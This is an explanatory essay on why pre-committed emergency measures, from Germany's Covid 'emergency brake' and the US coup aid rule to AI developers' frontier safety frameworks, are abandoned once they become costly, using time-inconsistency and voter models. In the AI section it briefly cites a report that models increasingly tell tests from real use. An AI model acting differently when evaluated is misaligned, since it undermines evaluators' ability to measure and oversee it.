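# Why pre-agreed emergency measures are abandoned when they become costly, and how to make them hold

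## What a pre-agreed emergency response is, and what counts as reneging

In March 2021 the German chancellor and the heads of the sixteen states agreed on an "emergency brake" against the coronavirus. Shops and other places that had just reopened were to close again wherever the seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row.

A pre-agreed emergency response is a promise to take a chosen action against a danger when an observable sign of it, the pre-committed trigger, appears. People agree on the action in advance so that they don't have to argue about it again when they see the sign. Governments have made such promises for smog, drought and coups abroad, and AI companies have published some of their own since 2023. The people who sign these promises give up almost nothing until the danger sign appears, and many of the promises fail at that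 point.

### Five parts

The German brake had five parts, and any commitment of this sort needs all of them.

- The trigger is the condition itself: more than 100 infections per 100,000 inhabitants on three consecutive days.
- The measurement is the way of finding out whether the condition holds. Germany relied on a seven-day count of infections, which depends, among other things, on how many people take a test.
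- Some person or body has to declare that the condition holds. The March agreement, as the Bundesregierung (2021), the federal government, published it, relied on the states to write the rules into their own orders. In April a bill before the Deutscher Bundestag (2021), the federal parliament, took the decision out of their hands: once a district had spent three days above the threshold, the restrictions would apply there from the day after next.
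- The action is whatever the parties promised to do, in this case to close things.
- The ending condition fixes when they may stop. Under the April bill, a district had to stay below 100 for five consecutive working days.

A promise can look complete and still lack some of these. Since the mid-1980s, US spending laws have barred most aid to any government whose military has overthrown an elected leader. The action is clear, and so is the condition for ending it: aid may resume once a democratically elected government has taken office. But in *Egypt in Crisis*, a briefing for Congress, Sharp (2013) pointed out that no US law defines a coup in which the military plays a "decisive role", and that the rule has no timetable. No one is required to declare that a coup has happened, either.

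### How the promise fails

That gap mattered in July 2013, when the Egyptian military removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. Egypt was due about $1.2 billion in American military aid that year. The Obama administration chose not to determine whether a coup had taken place. The Jerusalem Post reported that Deputy Secretary of State William Burns said the law did not require it to do so. An unnamed official added that making a determination was not in the national interest, according to a news report that the CIA (2017) later released among its papers. The administration did hold back four fighter jets and some economic aid, but without a determination, the law's restriction on aid did not take effect.

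Officials can also redefine the trigger. Arizona, Nevada, California and Mexico have agreed to take less water from the Colorado River as Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, falls below set levels. California's cuts begin below 1,045 feet. In August 2022 the Interior Department (2022) projected that the lake would end the year at 1,040.78 feet, but it set the 2023 cuts as though the level would be 1,047.61 feet, so California did not have to make any.

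Exemptions weaken the action without changing the trigger. Some German states introduced a "test option", which let shops keep serving customers who had tested negative when the threshold was exceeded. In April 2021 the retailers' association, Handelsverband Deutschland, protested that the federal bill would abolish this option. By 2023 the American coup rule also had exceptions for Egypt and Pakistan, and for any aid that the president considers necessary for national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2023).

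Delay is harder to see, because everyone involved can say that the measure is coming. Stage 3 of Delhi's smog plan covers readings above 400 on the city's air quality index. The index passed 400 on 12 November 2024, and stage 3 began on the 14th, as Deccan Herald reported from the Supreme Court hearing that followed. A lawyer for the authorities told the court that forecasters had expected the air to improve. According to LiveLaw's (2024) live record, Justice Abhay Oka answered that the authorities should have acted at once and could have moved back down a stage if the air did improve. The date of the crossing was also disputed. The India Environment Portal's *Order of the Supreme Court of India regarding severe air pollution* (2024) shows that the officials' minutes recorded it on the 13th, while the court's adviser put it on the 12th.

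A measure that starts on time may stop too soon. Sudan had been under the American coup rule since 1989 and was supposed to remain so until it had an elected government. But after a change of government in 2019, Congress authorised certain aid despite many of the legal restrictions, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service briefing. In 2021 the Sudanese military seized power again. The judges in Delhi guarded against an early end by ordering Stage 4 of the smog plan to continue until the court permitted otherwise, even if the index fell below the threshold (The Hindu, 2024). Stage 4 includes a ban on trucks entering the city and a halt to public construction.

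Finally, the promiser can withdraw the promise before an emergency triggers it, as the AI developer Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Withdrawal at least leaves a record that critics can point to, unlike the Egyptian case, where the law was unchanged and the administration could correctly say it had not broken it.

### When a change is reneging

People sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, so not every change counts as reneging. Reneging here means failing to carry out a promised measure, or withdrawing the promise, because the time has come to bear its costs, when the promiser has learned nothing that would have changed the original promise. Three questions help distinguish reneging from justified revision.

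Whether abandoning a measure counts as reneging depends partly on whether its cost was foreseeable when the promise was made. Whoever chose the threshold of 100 knew, or should have known, that closing shops would hurt shopkeepers, so those losses are not new information. The case is different if nobody could have anticipated the cost.

One test of whether a change counts as reneging is whether anyone has learned something new about the danger. The German retailers argued that shops had been shown to carry no raised risk of infection, and they cited guidance from the national public health institute. If they were right, that was a proper ground for revising the rule. But the retailers also stood to lose most from the rule, and they made their argument in the month it began to hurt them, which is when claims of this kind usually appear. Such claims may still be true, but they need to be checked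 by someone with no stake in the answer.

One test is whether the promiser made the change openly and before the trigger was met. This is mostly a test of motive, because someone who revises a rule just before the trigger is met, or afterward, knows exactly whom the revision will spare, which they would not yet know in quiet times. An open and early change can still be reneging if the only difference is that the promiser has become less willing to bear the burden, and a late change can be justified if the information behind it arrived late.

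The American handling of Egypt does badly on all three. Officials had serious interests in military cooperation and passage through the Suez Canal, but those interests were just as visible when Congress renewed the coup rule in its spending act for 2012. Nobody had learned anything new about coups, and the administration avoided the rule by staying silent after the coup. The officials in Delhi have a better defence, since a forecast is information about the danger. It is still not very good, because the plan already allowed for improving air by letting them return to a lower stage, so the forecast gave them no reason to wait.

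Lake Mead is much harder to judge. The extra seven feet represented real water. In 2022 the federal government had held back 480,000 acre-feet (about 590 million cubic metres) upstream to protect Lake Powell, whose surface was about 30 feet above the lowest level at which its dam can generate power. The Interior Department counted that water as though it had flowed on to Lake Mead, and it published both figures and the arithmetic. If the water had not been held back, Lake Mead would have stood near the higher level, and California would still have owed nothing.

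On the other hand, the cuts to California were foreseeable, since the states had negotiated them in 2019 for a drought of just this kind. People had since learned that the drought was worse than they had hoped, which is hardly an argument for smaller cuts. Interior officials also made the adjustment just as Lake Mead was nearing the lower level. On balance, the adjustment looks closer to revision than to reneging, because the water held upstream had changed what the lake's level measured. A critic who cares about how much water is left in the whole river system, and not about how its users share a shortage, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

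### Why anyone commits in advance

One reason to agree on emergency measures in advance, even though they are often abandoned, is speed. A body that has to debate the danger, the remedy and the threshold all at once during an emergency will act late. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024) applies this point to AI. It calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI systems reach certain levels of ability and relax if progress slows, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Such rules also have the political advantage that people who disagree about whether a danger is two years away or fifty can sign the same conditional promise, since those who expect nothing to happen also expect never to have to carry it out.

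A promise can also change what other people do before the trigger is met. Army officers who expect a coup to end American aid have one more reason not to attempt one. The promise deters them only if they believe it, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* warns that a delayed declaration, or none, can signal acceptance and weaken the norm against coups. A promise can also change what happens inside the organisation that makes it. Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to increase hiring to have the promised protections ready in time.

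Another reason to commit in advance is to protect a decision from pressures that the decision-maker expects to face later. A minister may know in March that retailers' complaints will be hard to resist in April, and may want the decision out of reach by then. The underlying problem is time inconsistency, in which the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to act. Promises made for this reason are also under the most strain, because the people who have to keep them will face the same pressures the promises were meant to withstand.

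Committing early also makes the response rigid. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that declaring too soon that a coup has happened can turn a shaky attempt into a completed one.

### The AI terms

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust little by little as they process text and other data. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. It requires specialised chips, electricity and time, and using more of it has generally produced more capable models. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A compute pause is a temporary halt to training, or to other AI work, above a stated amount of computing.

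A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and the actions they promise differ a good deal. At the highest level of risk, OpenAI promised to stop development until specified safeguards were in place, Meta promised to stop development, and Nvidia called for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

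The promises in these frameworks are if-then commitments. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) uses the phrase and asks companies to specify the measures they would take if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their systems. The best-known statement of the idea came eleven months later, in a primer that Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 and credited the term to an earlier paper. In his version, if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if the protections are not ready.

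Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious non-expert through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success, say above 10 percent. The developer could release the model only if determined users reliably failed to extract the advice, and could store it only where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that could not do both should not keep the model at all.

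This trigger is very hard to measure. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, so developers use substitutes, such as biology exam questions, and leave a margin for error. In its first framework, Anthropic planned to test models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. The tests can still miss things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

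The company itself usually has to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. It also bears the cost of the response, and there are no standardised outside audits. Even so, in 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. They could keep selling the model with those safeguards in place, whereas a halt would have stopped sales. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold if they required a halt. He wrote that, in the long run, such promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

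## Why a sound promise stops being worth keeping

Officials who expect to come under pressure have an obvious reason to commit themselves in advance. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave another reason, which applies even to officials whom no lobby can influence. They showed that a government that picks the best available policy at every moment can end up worse off than one that cannot change course. This was surprising because freedom to choose had seemed harmless. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts the earlier argument against fixed rules, which was that a government without a rule could always adopt the rule's policy if it was a good one.

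### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain where nobody should build. They gave no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose living on the plain is worth 20 to the homeowners. A flood will come and do 100 of damage, and a levee that would prevent all of it costs 60.

The best outcome is an empty plain, which is worth zero. If the owners believe that the government won't build a levee, they weigh 20 of enjoyment against 100 of damage and stay away. So the government announces that it won't build one, which is sound policy.

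Suppose the owners build the houses regardless. The government can then spend 60 on a levee or let the flood destroy 100, and it prefers the levee. The owners can predict this, so they build. Society ends up with 20 − 60 = −40, when it could have had zero.

Owners build on the plain even though their own taxes help pay for the levee. King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, analyzed the example as a formal game and found that the number of owners matters. A lone owner who had to pay for the whole levee would stay off the plain. But suppose a hundred owners share the cost equally wherever they live. Each gains 0.2 from living on the plain and pays 0.6 toward the levee. An owner who expects the other ninety-nine to build on the plain knows that the levee will be built and the tax will be due either way, so he would only lose the 0.2 by staying away.

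King also found a second, better outcome. If every owner expects the others to stay away, nobody builds, because the government would not spend 60 to save one house. A promise the government could not keep under pressure may therefore survive for years because nobody tests it. King adds that the owners would all support a ban if they could vote on it before choosing where to live, and would all support the levee if they could vote on it after moving in.

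Everyone in this example is honest and far-sighted, and the government wants what the citizens want. Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that myopia does not cause the problem, since each decision takes its effects on the whole future into account. But each decision ignores how people's expectations of it shaped their earlier choices. The owners chose where to build by guessing what the government would do later, and by the time the government acts, it can no longer influence that choice. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no interests conflict.

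### The Samaritan's dilemma

Two years before Kydland and Prescott's paper, the economist James Buchanan described a problem similar to the flood-plain one, which he called the Samaritan's dilemma. People protect themselves too little because they expect a rescue, and the rescuer cannot credibly refuse. In ProMarket's retelling of the essay, the Samaritan gives money to someone who takes it and does not work. If the Samaritan stopped giving, the recipient would eventually find work, but the Samaritan would have to watch them go hungry in the meantime, so the payments continue.

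Buchanan blamed this partly on character, saying that people had grown "soft" and lacked the strategic courage to accept pain now for a better result later. That explanation is harsher than Kydland and Prescott's, and it suggests an easier solution, which is to have braver officials.

But once the houses are standing, a government that refuses to build the levee leaves society at 20 − 100 = −80, which is twice as bad as giving in. Calvo (2009) argues in *Dumping Russia in 1998 and Lehman ten years later* that something like this happened in August 1998. Investors knew that Russia's budget deficit was unsustainable, but they expected the International Monetary Fund and other lenders to step in. None did, Russia defaulted, and the average interest premium on emerging-market debt rose above 15 percentage points. The Fund then lent generously to Brazil. In Calvo's view, refusing a rescue that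 everyone expects makes sense only if it makes the next refusal believable, and the loan to Brazil destroyed that credibility.

Compensating owners after the flood also leaves society at −80 with the figures above, because the payments only move the loss from the owners to the taxpayers. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) describes a government that warns people it won't help them, sees pictures of rooftops above the water, and then pays for everything.

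### When the reward comes first

The government on the flood plain promises to withhold something from other people, whereas in most emergency commitments the promiser agrees to bear a burden itself.

The standard example is a tax on investment. In *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (Chari 1988), a government wants people to invest, so it promises to tax the returns lightly. Once they have invested, a heavy tax can no longer discourage that investment, and it would let the government cut taxes on wages, which do discourage work. A government that cared only about its citizens' welfare would therefore break its promise. Kydland and Prescott point out that patents have the same structure. The promise of a monopoly encourages invention, but once the invention exists, everyone but the patent holder would be better off without the monopoly.

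Those who make an emergency promise gain trust, investment or lenient treatment when they sign, but bear the burden of keeping it only later, if the danger sign ever appears. A company that promises to halt work at some level of danger may attract staff and escape stricter regulation in the year it signs. By the time the danger appears, the company has already had these benefits, and halting will not earn them again.

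In the tax example, people do not reward such a promise. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two won the Nobel memorial prize in economics, works out the extreme case, in which savers foresee a tax of 100 percent and save nothing. People probably still reward emergency promises because it is harder to predict whether they will be kept. The trigger may never come, nobody knows in advance what the measure will cost, and outsiders cannot tell which promisers would go through with it.

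### The condition for keeping a commitment

All of this fits into one inequality. When the trigger comes, the promiser has two options.

- Acting costs C. It also leaves whatever harm the action fails to prevent. If H is the whole harm and s the share that the action averts, what remains is (1 − s) × H. The promiser gives that harm a weight of w, so the total burden of acting is C + w × (1 − s) × H.
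- Reneging leaves the whole harm, which weighs w × H, and adds a penalty P and a loss of reputation R. The total burden is w × H + P + R.

The promiser acts if acting is no worse than reneging. Taking w × (1 − s) × H away from both sides leaves the condition for keeping a commitment:

w × s × H + P + R ≥ C

All the amounts have to be in the same unit, whether money or something vaguer, such as political pain.

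- H, the size of the harm, is the damage that follows if nobody acts. If the damage is uncertain, H is the damage multiplied by its probability.
- s, the share averted, is 1 if the promiser alone controls the danger. It is lower if others can cause the same harm.
- w, the weight on future harm, is 1 for someone who minds the harm as much as an equal loss to themselves today. It falls when the harm will land on other people or in later years, and present bias and approaching elections can lower it further.
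- P, the penalty, covers fines, lost licences and anything else that someone would impose for a breach, scaled down by the chance that they let it pass.
- R, the loss of reputation, is what the promiser would forgo later because people had stopped believing its promises.
- C, the cost of acting, is what the measure costs the promiser at that moment, in sales, votes or a lost lead.

Take a measure that costs 10 and a harm of 40.

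| w | s | P + R | Left side | Against C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 20 | The promiser acts |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | The promiser reneges |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 11 | The promiser acts |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | The promiser reneges |

A promiser who gives the harm a weight of 0.5 and can prevent all of it acts without outside pressure. At a weight of 0.2 the same promiser reneges, though penalties and loss of reputation totaling only 3 are enough to reverse the decision. In the last row the weight is 0.5 again, but rivals continue the dangerous activity, so stopping prevents only 30 percent of the harm. Penalties and loss of reputation would then have to total 4 to make the promiser stop.

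That last promiser is abandoning a measure that is still worth taking. Stopping would avert 0.3 × 40 = 12 of harm at a cost of 10, so the world would gain 2. The promiser counts only half of the harm averted, which is 6, and so sees a loss of 4.

Yet the same promiser could have signed in good faith. Suppose that signing brought 5 in trust and investment, and that there was a one-in-ten chance of the trigger ever being met. Keeping the promise would mean a net loss of 4 in that event, or 0.4 on average, so signing and keeping the promise was worth 5 − 0.4 = 4.6. Once the trigger is met, the promiser has the 5 whether or not it keeps the promise, so the reward for signing cancels out of the inequality and only the loss of 4 affects the decision. Breaking the promise is now the better choice, even though the promiser's values and estimates are the same as when it signed, which is time inconsistency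 in Kydland and Prescott's sense.

In an older kind of time inconsistency, the promiser's preferences do change. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces it to 1950s work on saving by the economist Robert Strotz. In the inequality, it appears as a w that falls from 0.5 at the signing to 0.2 when the trigger comes. The two kinds can easily occur together, and they look much the same from outside. But a promiser who faces only Kydland and Prescott's kind will not solve the problem by keeping the values they held at the signing. They need a larger P, R or s, or a w higher than it was then.

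The inequality also applies to the flood plain. Once the houses are built, refusing the levee means losing 100 instead of 60, so C is 40. Refusing also prevents no harm on this plain, because the building that the promise was meant to deter has already happened. The term w × s × H is therefore zero, and the promise holds only if P + R is at least 40. This makes a promise to refuse a rescue much harder to keep than a promise to prevent a disaster, where concern about the harm itself gives a further reason to keep it.

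### What a reputation can support

R is the only term that can keep a promise in force when no outsider enforces it and the promiser cares little about the victims. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) works out how far R can do this for promises about inflation. A government can briefly raise employment, or shrink the real value of its debts, by creating more inflation than people expected, so it is tempted to promise stable prices and then inflate anyway.

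Suppose each percentage point of surprise inflation is worth 4 to the government, and inflation of x percent does damage of x²/2, whether or not anyone expected it. If people expect zero, the government's best choice is 4 percent, which brings 16 in benefits and 8 in damage, a net gain of 8. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation. The following year, people no longer trust the government and expect 4 percent. The government's best choice is still 4 percent, but now it surprises nobody, so it does 8 in damage and brings no benefit. They call this loss, discounted because it comes a year later, the enforcement. The promise holds only if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation.

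With these figures, if the government values a loss next year at 90 percent of the same loss today, the enforcement is 7.2, smaller than the temptation of 8, so people will not believe a promise of zero inflation. Under Barro and Gordon's formula, the lowest inflation rate people would believe is about 0.2 percent, or about 1.3 percent if the government values next year's losses at only half of today's. These results depend on how Barro and Gordon model the damage, and they say the ideal promise might hold under other assumptions. It seems safer to conclude that a reputation may support a modest promise when it cannot support the best one.

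The mechanism depends on there being another occasion when trust will be valuable, so it is weak for emergencies, which are rare. Suppose the promiser who needs 4 from penalties and reputation will gain 10 from being believed the next time it matters. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that gain is worth about 9.5 today if the next time is a year away, and the promise holds. If the next time is twenty years away, the gain is worth about 3.8, which is less than the 4 needed, and the promise fails. Rarity also leaves the promiser with no record. People can look up how a central bank behaved in each of the past forty years, but a government that has never faced a particular emergency has had no chance to show what it would do.

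A promise is harder to sustain when everyone knows when the dealings will end. Cheating on the final occasion can't be punished, so nobody expects the promise to hold then. That removes the punishment for cheating on the occasion before, and so on back to the start. Barro and Gordon assume no known end for this reason, and Chari finds that reputation can sometimes sustain even the best policy when the horizon is endless, but not when it is finite. In practice the unravelling is probably less complete. Barro and Gordon mention other models in which people are unsure what sort of policymaker they face, and in those models some good behaviour can survive a known end. An end that is only likely also weakens the promise, because it works like a higher discount rate.

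An office-holder who is about to leave has less reason to keep a promise, even if the office will last for centuries. Carrying out the promised measure burdens the office-holder now, while the loss of trust from breaking the promise falls on the successor. A company that believes its next product will settle the competition for good sees itself in a similar position. If the harm is catastrophic enough, there may be nobody left to withhold trust from whoever broke the promise.

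Emergencies also raise the temptation to break a promise. Barro and Gordon expect governments to care less about later years during a war, and to gain more from surprise inflation. When they let these gains vary from year to year in their model, the policymaker accepts some pain in ordinary years to build credibility, then gives it up in emergencies by creating surprise inflation. This may be sensible monetary policy, but it weakens the hope that a government's general reputation will make it carry out a painful measure in a crisis, because that is when it has the most to gain from sacrificing its reputation.

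R also depends on whether anyone can identify the breach. Barro and Gordon consider a case in which inflation depends partly on events outside the government's control, so people can't be sure whether the government caused it. People then have to punish any result above some limit, and will sometimes punish an honest government. The officials in Delhi who waited for the air to improve, and the American officials who never decided whether Egypt had had a coup, both benefited from similar uncertainty. Open withdrawal damages a promiser's reputation more than delay or silence does, which may be why promisers so often delay or say nothing.

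### Promises that hold anyway

Governments often keep promises that, on this account, they should break. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum argues that a central bank will not necessarily produce too much inflation just because nothing binds it. The bank can respond to booms and slumps as they come and still keep inflation low on average by declining to chase gains that it knows will not last. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, also thought that the academic literature had picked the wrong problem. On the idea that a trusted central bank can bring inflation down with less harm to society, Blinder wrote, "I do not know a shred of evidence that supports it" (quoted in Danny Reviews' *Central Banking*).

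The American record gives them some support. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* reports that US inflation averaged 5.2 percent a year from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0 percent from 1990 to early 2018. No formal rule forced the Federal Reserve to keep inflation low, and it announced no numerical target until 2012.

One reply is that governments redesigned many central banks to address this problem. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, reformers in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on the research that Kydland and Prescott began, and their reforms contributed to the low inflation that followed. I think the better reply, and the decisive one for emergencies, is that the inequality allows some promises to hold. A central bank makes the same kind of decision in public several times a year and expects to keep doing so indefinitely, so it is hard to think of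 a promiser with a larger R. Someone who has promised to close the shops, or to stop a profitable line of research, may face that decision only once in a career and has almost none of these advantages.

Blinder's remark about evidence is more troublesome. If a central bank gains little from being trusted, then R is smaller than Barro and Gordon supposed, and something else must have kept inflation down. Most likely, the officials cared about the result and understood that surprises would not help for long, which means a high w in the inequality. This speaks well of central bankers, but relying on it in an emergency means hoping that the right people will be in office.

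McCallum's second point applies to every remedy that works through P. Some economists had proposed contracts under which a government would penalise its central bank for inflation. McCallum answered that such a contract only relocates the problem, because the government that must enforce it faces the same temptation as the bank. A penalty belongs on the left side of the inequality only if whoever must impose it will still want to when the time comes.

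## Why leaders give future harm too little weight

Ordinary psychology somewhat lowers w, the weight a promiser gives to future harm. Leaders' jobs probably lower it more, because voters and investors see some results of a decision much more clearly than others.

### Present bias

Economists often assume that people discount the future at a steady rate. If a loss next year counts for 95 percent of the same loss today, then a loss in eleven years counts for 95 percent of the same loss in ten. Steady discounting can make people neglect the future, but it doesn't make them change their minds as a date approaches. Present bias does, because it gives extra weight to whatever falls now over anything that falls later. David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) popularised a simple formula for it, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had devised in 1968 to study saving across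 generations:

U = u₀ + β × (δ × u₁ + δ² × u₂ + δ³ × u₃ + …)

U is how good a plan looks today. The gain or loss today is u₀, the one a year from now is u₁, and so on. Delta (δ) is the steady yearly discount. Beta (β) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of everything after today by the same proportion, so a person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 0.95, and a measure costs 10 and averts a harm of 16 one year after the promiser pays for it.

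| When the promiser decides | Cost as it feels then | Harm averted as it feels then | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ahead | 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 = 5.7 | 0.6 × 0.95² × 16 = 8.7 | +3.0 |
| On the day | 10 | 0.6 × 0.95 × 16 = 9.1 | −0.9 |

When a leader agrees to a measure a year ahead, its cost and the harm it would prevent are both in the future. β reduces the weight on each equally, so the leader signs in good faith. When the measure comes due, the cost is immediate, so β reduces only the weight on the harm. The harm's weight relative to the cost falls from 0.95 to 0.57.

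A steadily impatient person, with a β of 1 and a δ of 0.6, judges the same measure slightly worse than doing nothing both a year ahead (6 against 5.8) and on the day (10 against 9.6). This person never agrees to the measure, so they have no agreement to break later.

A β of 0.6 is probably too low for most people. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had students divide tedious work, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between an earlier and a later date. The students chose in advance, then chose again on the earlier date and put off more of the work. Their choices implied a β of about 0.9. With that β, the promiser in the table would keep the promise, because the harm averted would feel like 13.7 on the day. Only a measure that averts between about 10.5 and 11.7 of harm would look worthwhile a year ahead but not on the day. If leaders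 resemble these students, present bias alone will undo only promises that were barely worth making, and something else must explain why leaders abandon the better ones.

### What voters reward

Elections may be one reason leaders give future harm too little weight. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or only for paying out afterward. They matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief spending came after a disaster and went mostly to people such as farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness spending paid for measures such as flood control and firefighter training beforehand. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted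 for national swings, so that a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the result.

Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Both figures are rough. The standard error of the first implies a range of about $1.60 to $13, and an additional project would probably return less than the average one. But even the bottom of that range is more than the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

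Despite its title, "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" gives little evidence that voters discount the future. Voters responded to relief from the year before the election about as much as to relief over three years. They ignored preparedness projects even when a president had started and finished them within one term, and they ignored large projects as much as small ones. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris.

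Later work in Europe found a similar pattern. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found that prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on French towns' budgets, but that voters did not reward mayors for them. Relief after the 2002 Elbe flood in Germany raised the governing party's vote by 7 percentage points in affected areas, according to PoliSciData's *Voter Gratitude Persists*. A quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009.

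When researchers ask people directly, however, most say they prefer prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent said the government should put prevention first and 20 percent chose relief. The respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election, knowing that any extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from raising prevention spending as from raising relief spending. Referendum results give the survey some support. At general elections between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82 percent of the eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures referred to them, compared with about 75 percent of all measures referred this way. But eleven is a small sample, and some of those votes came soon after a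 disaster.

Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters value prevention but rarely hear about it, which would reconcile these results. They told survey respondents what each governor had spent, whereas real voters see the cheque that arrives after a flood but may never learn about the drain that kept the water out. Politicians may also misjudge voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief, whereas legislators typically think it cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

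These findings are more encouraging for leaders who want to build levees than for those who have to close shops. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the survey, says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it will avoid. An emergency closure will often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. It also takes away people's income, which is harder to accept than a small rise in everyone's taxes.

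Public concern also fades. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The later poll counted only one concern per person, which explains some of the drop but hardly all of it.

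### Why rational voters may punish prevention

Voters who understand the danger and care about the future may still fail to support prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) modelled an election in which voters do not know politicians' motives. The model's voters are fully rational and certain that the incumbent spends too little on prevention, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

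An invented example shows how hidden motives could have this effect. Of 100 governors, 80 are honest and 20 want contracts for their friends. Each year, 8 of the honest governors face a danger that calls for a large prevention budget, and they ask for one. The 20 dishonest governors ask every year. Since 20 of the 28 who ask are dishonest, voters who can't inspect the danger themselves have good reason to vote out anyone who asks. The honest governors learn not to ask, even when the danger is real. Voters know that they are getting too little protection, but they gain nothing by replacing the incumbent, because a challenger would face the same suspicion and behave in the same way.

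People may be less willing to pay for disaster prevention when they distrust their leaders. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline tested this by giving some players money that they could contribute toward preventing a simulated disaster. A leader knew the true cost of prevention and could exaggerate it. When the rules let leaders profit from overpayment, the other players trusted them less and contributed less. In *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Andrews suggested to UConn Today that people would trust leaders more if the leaders committed the funds to a definite plan in advance. She cited an Oklahoma mayor who had embezzled about $4 million of loosely planned prevention money. A detailed advance commitment may therefore help win support for a measure as well as bind the leader.

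### The politician's position

A precaution that works can look unnecessary afterward. If a floodgate keeps a town dry, nobody can be sure that the town would have flooded without it. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models an incumbent who knows the probability of a disaster better than voters do. The incumbent loses the election if an unprevented disaster strikes, and also loses if voters discover that a precaution was needless. If voters always find out whether a precaution was needed, the incumbent has the best chance of re-election by acting only when a disaster is more likely than not. So even if a precaution is worth its cost to voters at any probability above 10 percent, an incumbent who knows that the probability is 30 percent will do nothing.

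This incumbent is more willing to take a precaution when people may never learn whether it was needed. If there is an even chance that nobody ever finds out, the incumbent acts when the probability of danger is above one-third. If nobody can ever find out, the incumbent acts on any chance of danger, however small, because voters in the model correctly reason that an incumbent who acted probably had grounds to. Real voters may instead take a quiet year as proof that there was never any danger, so a successful precaution would hurt the incumbent politically. In the same model, voters who also use the decision to judge the incumbent's competence end up worse off, because every incumbent then makes the same choice regardless of the warnings.

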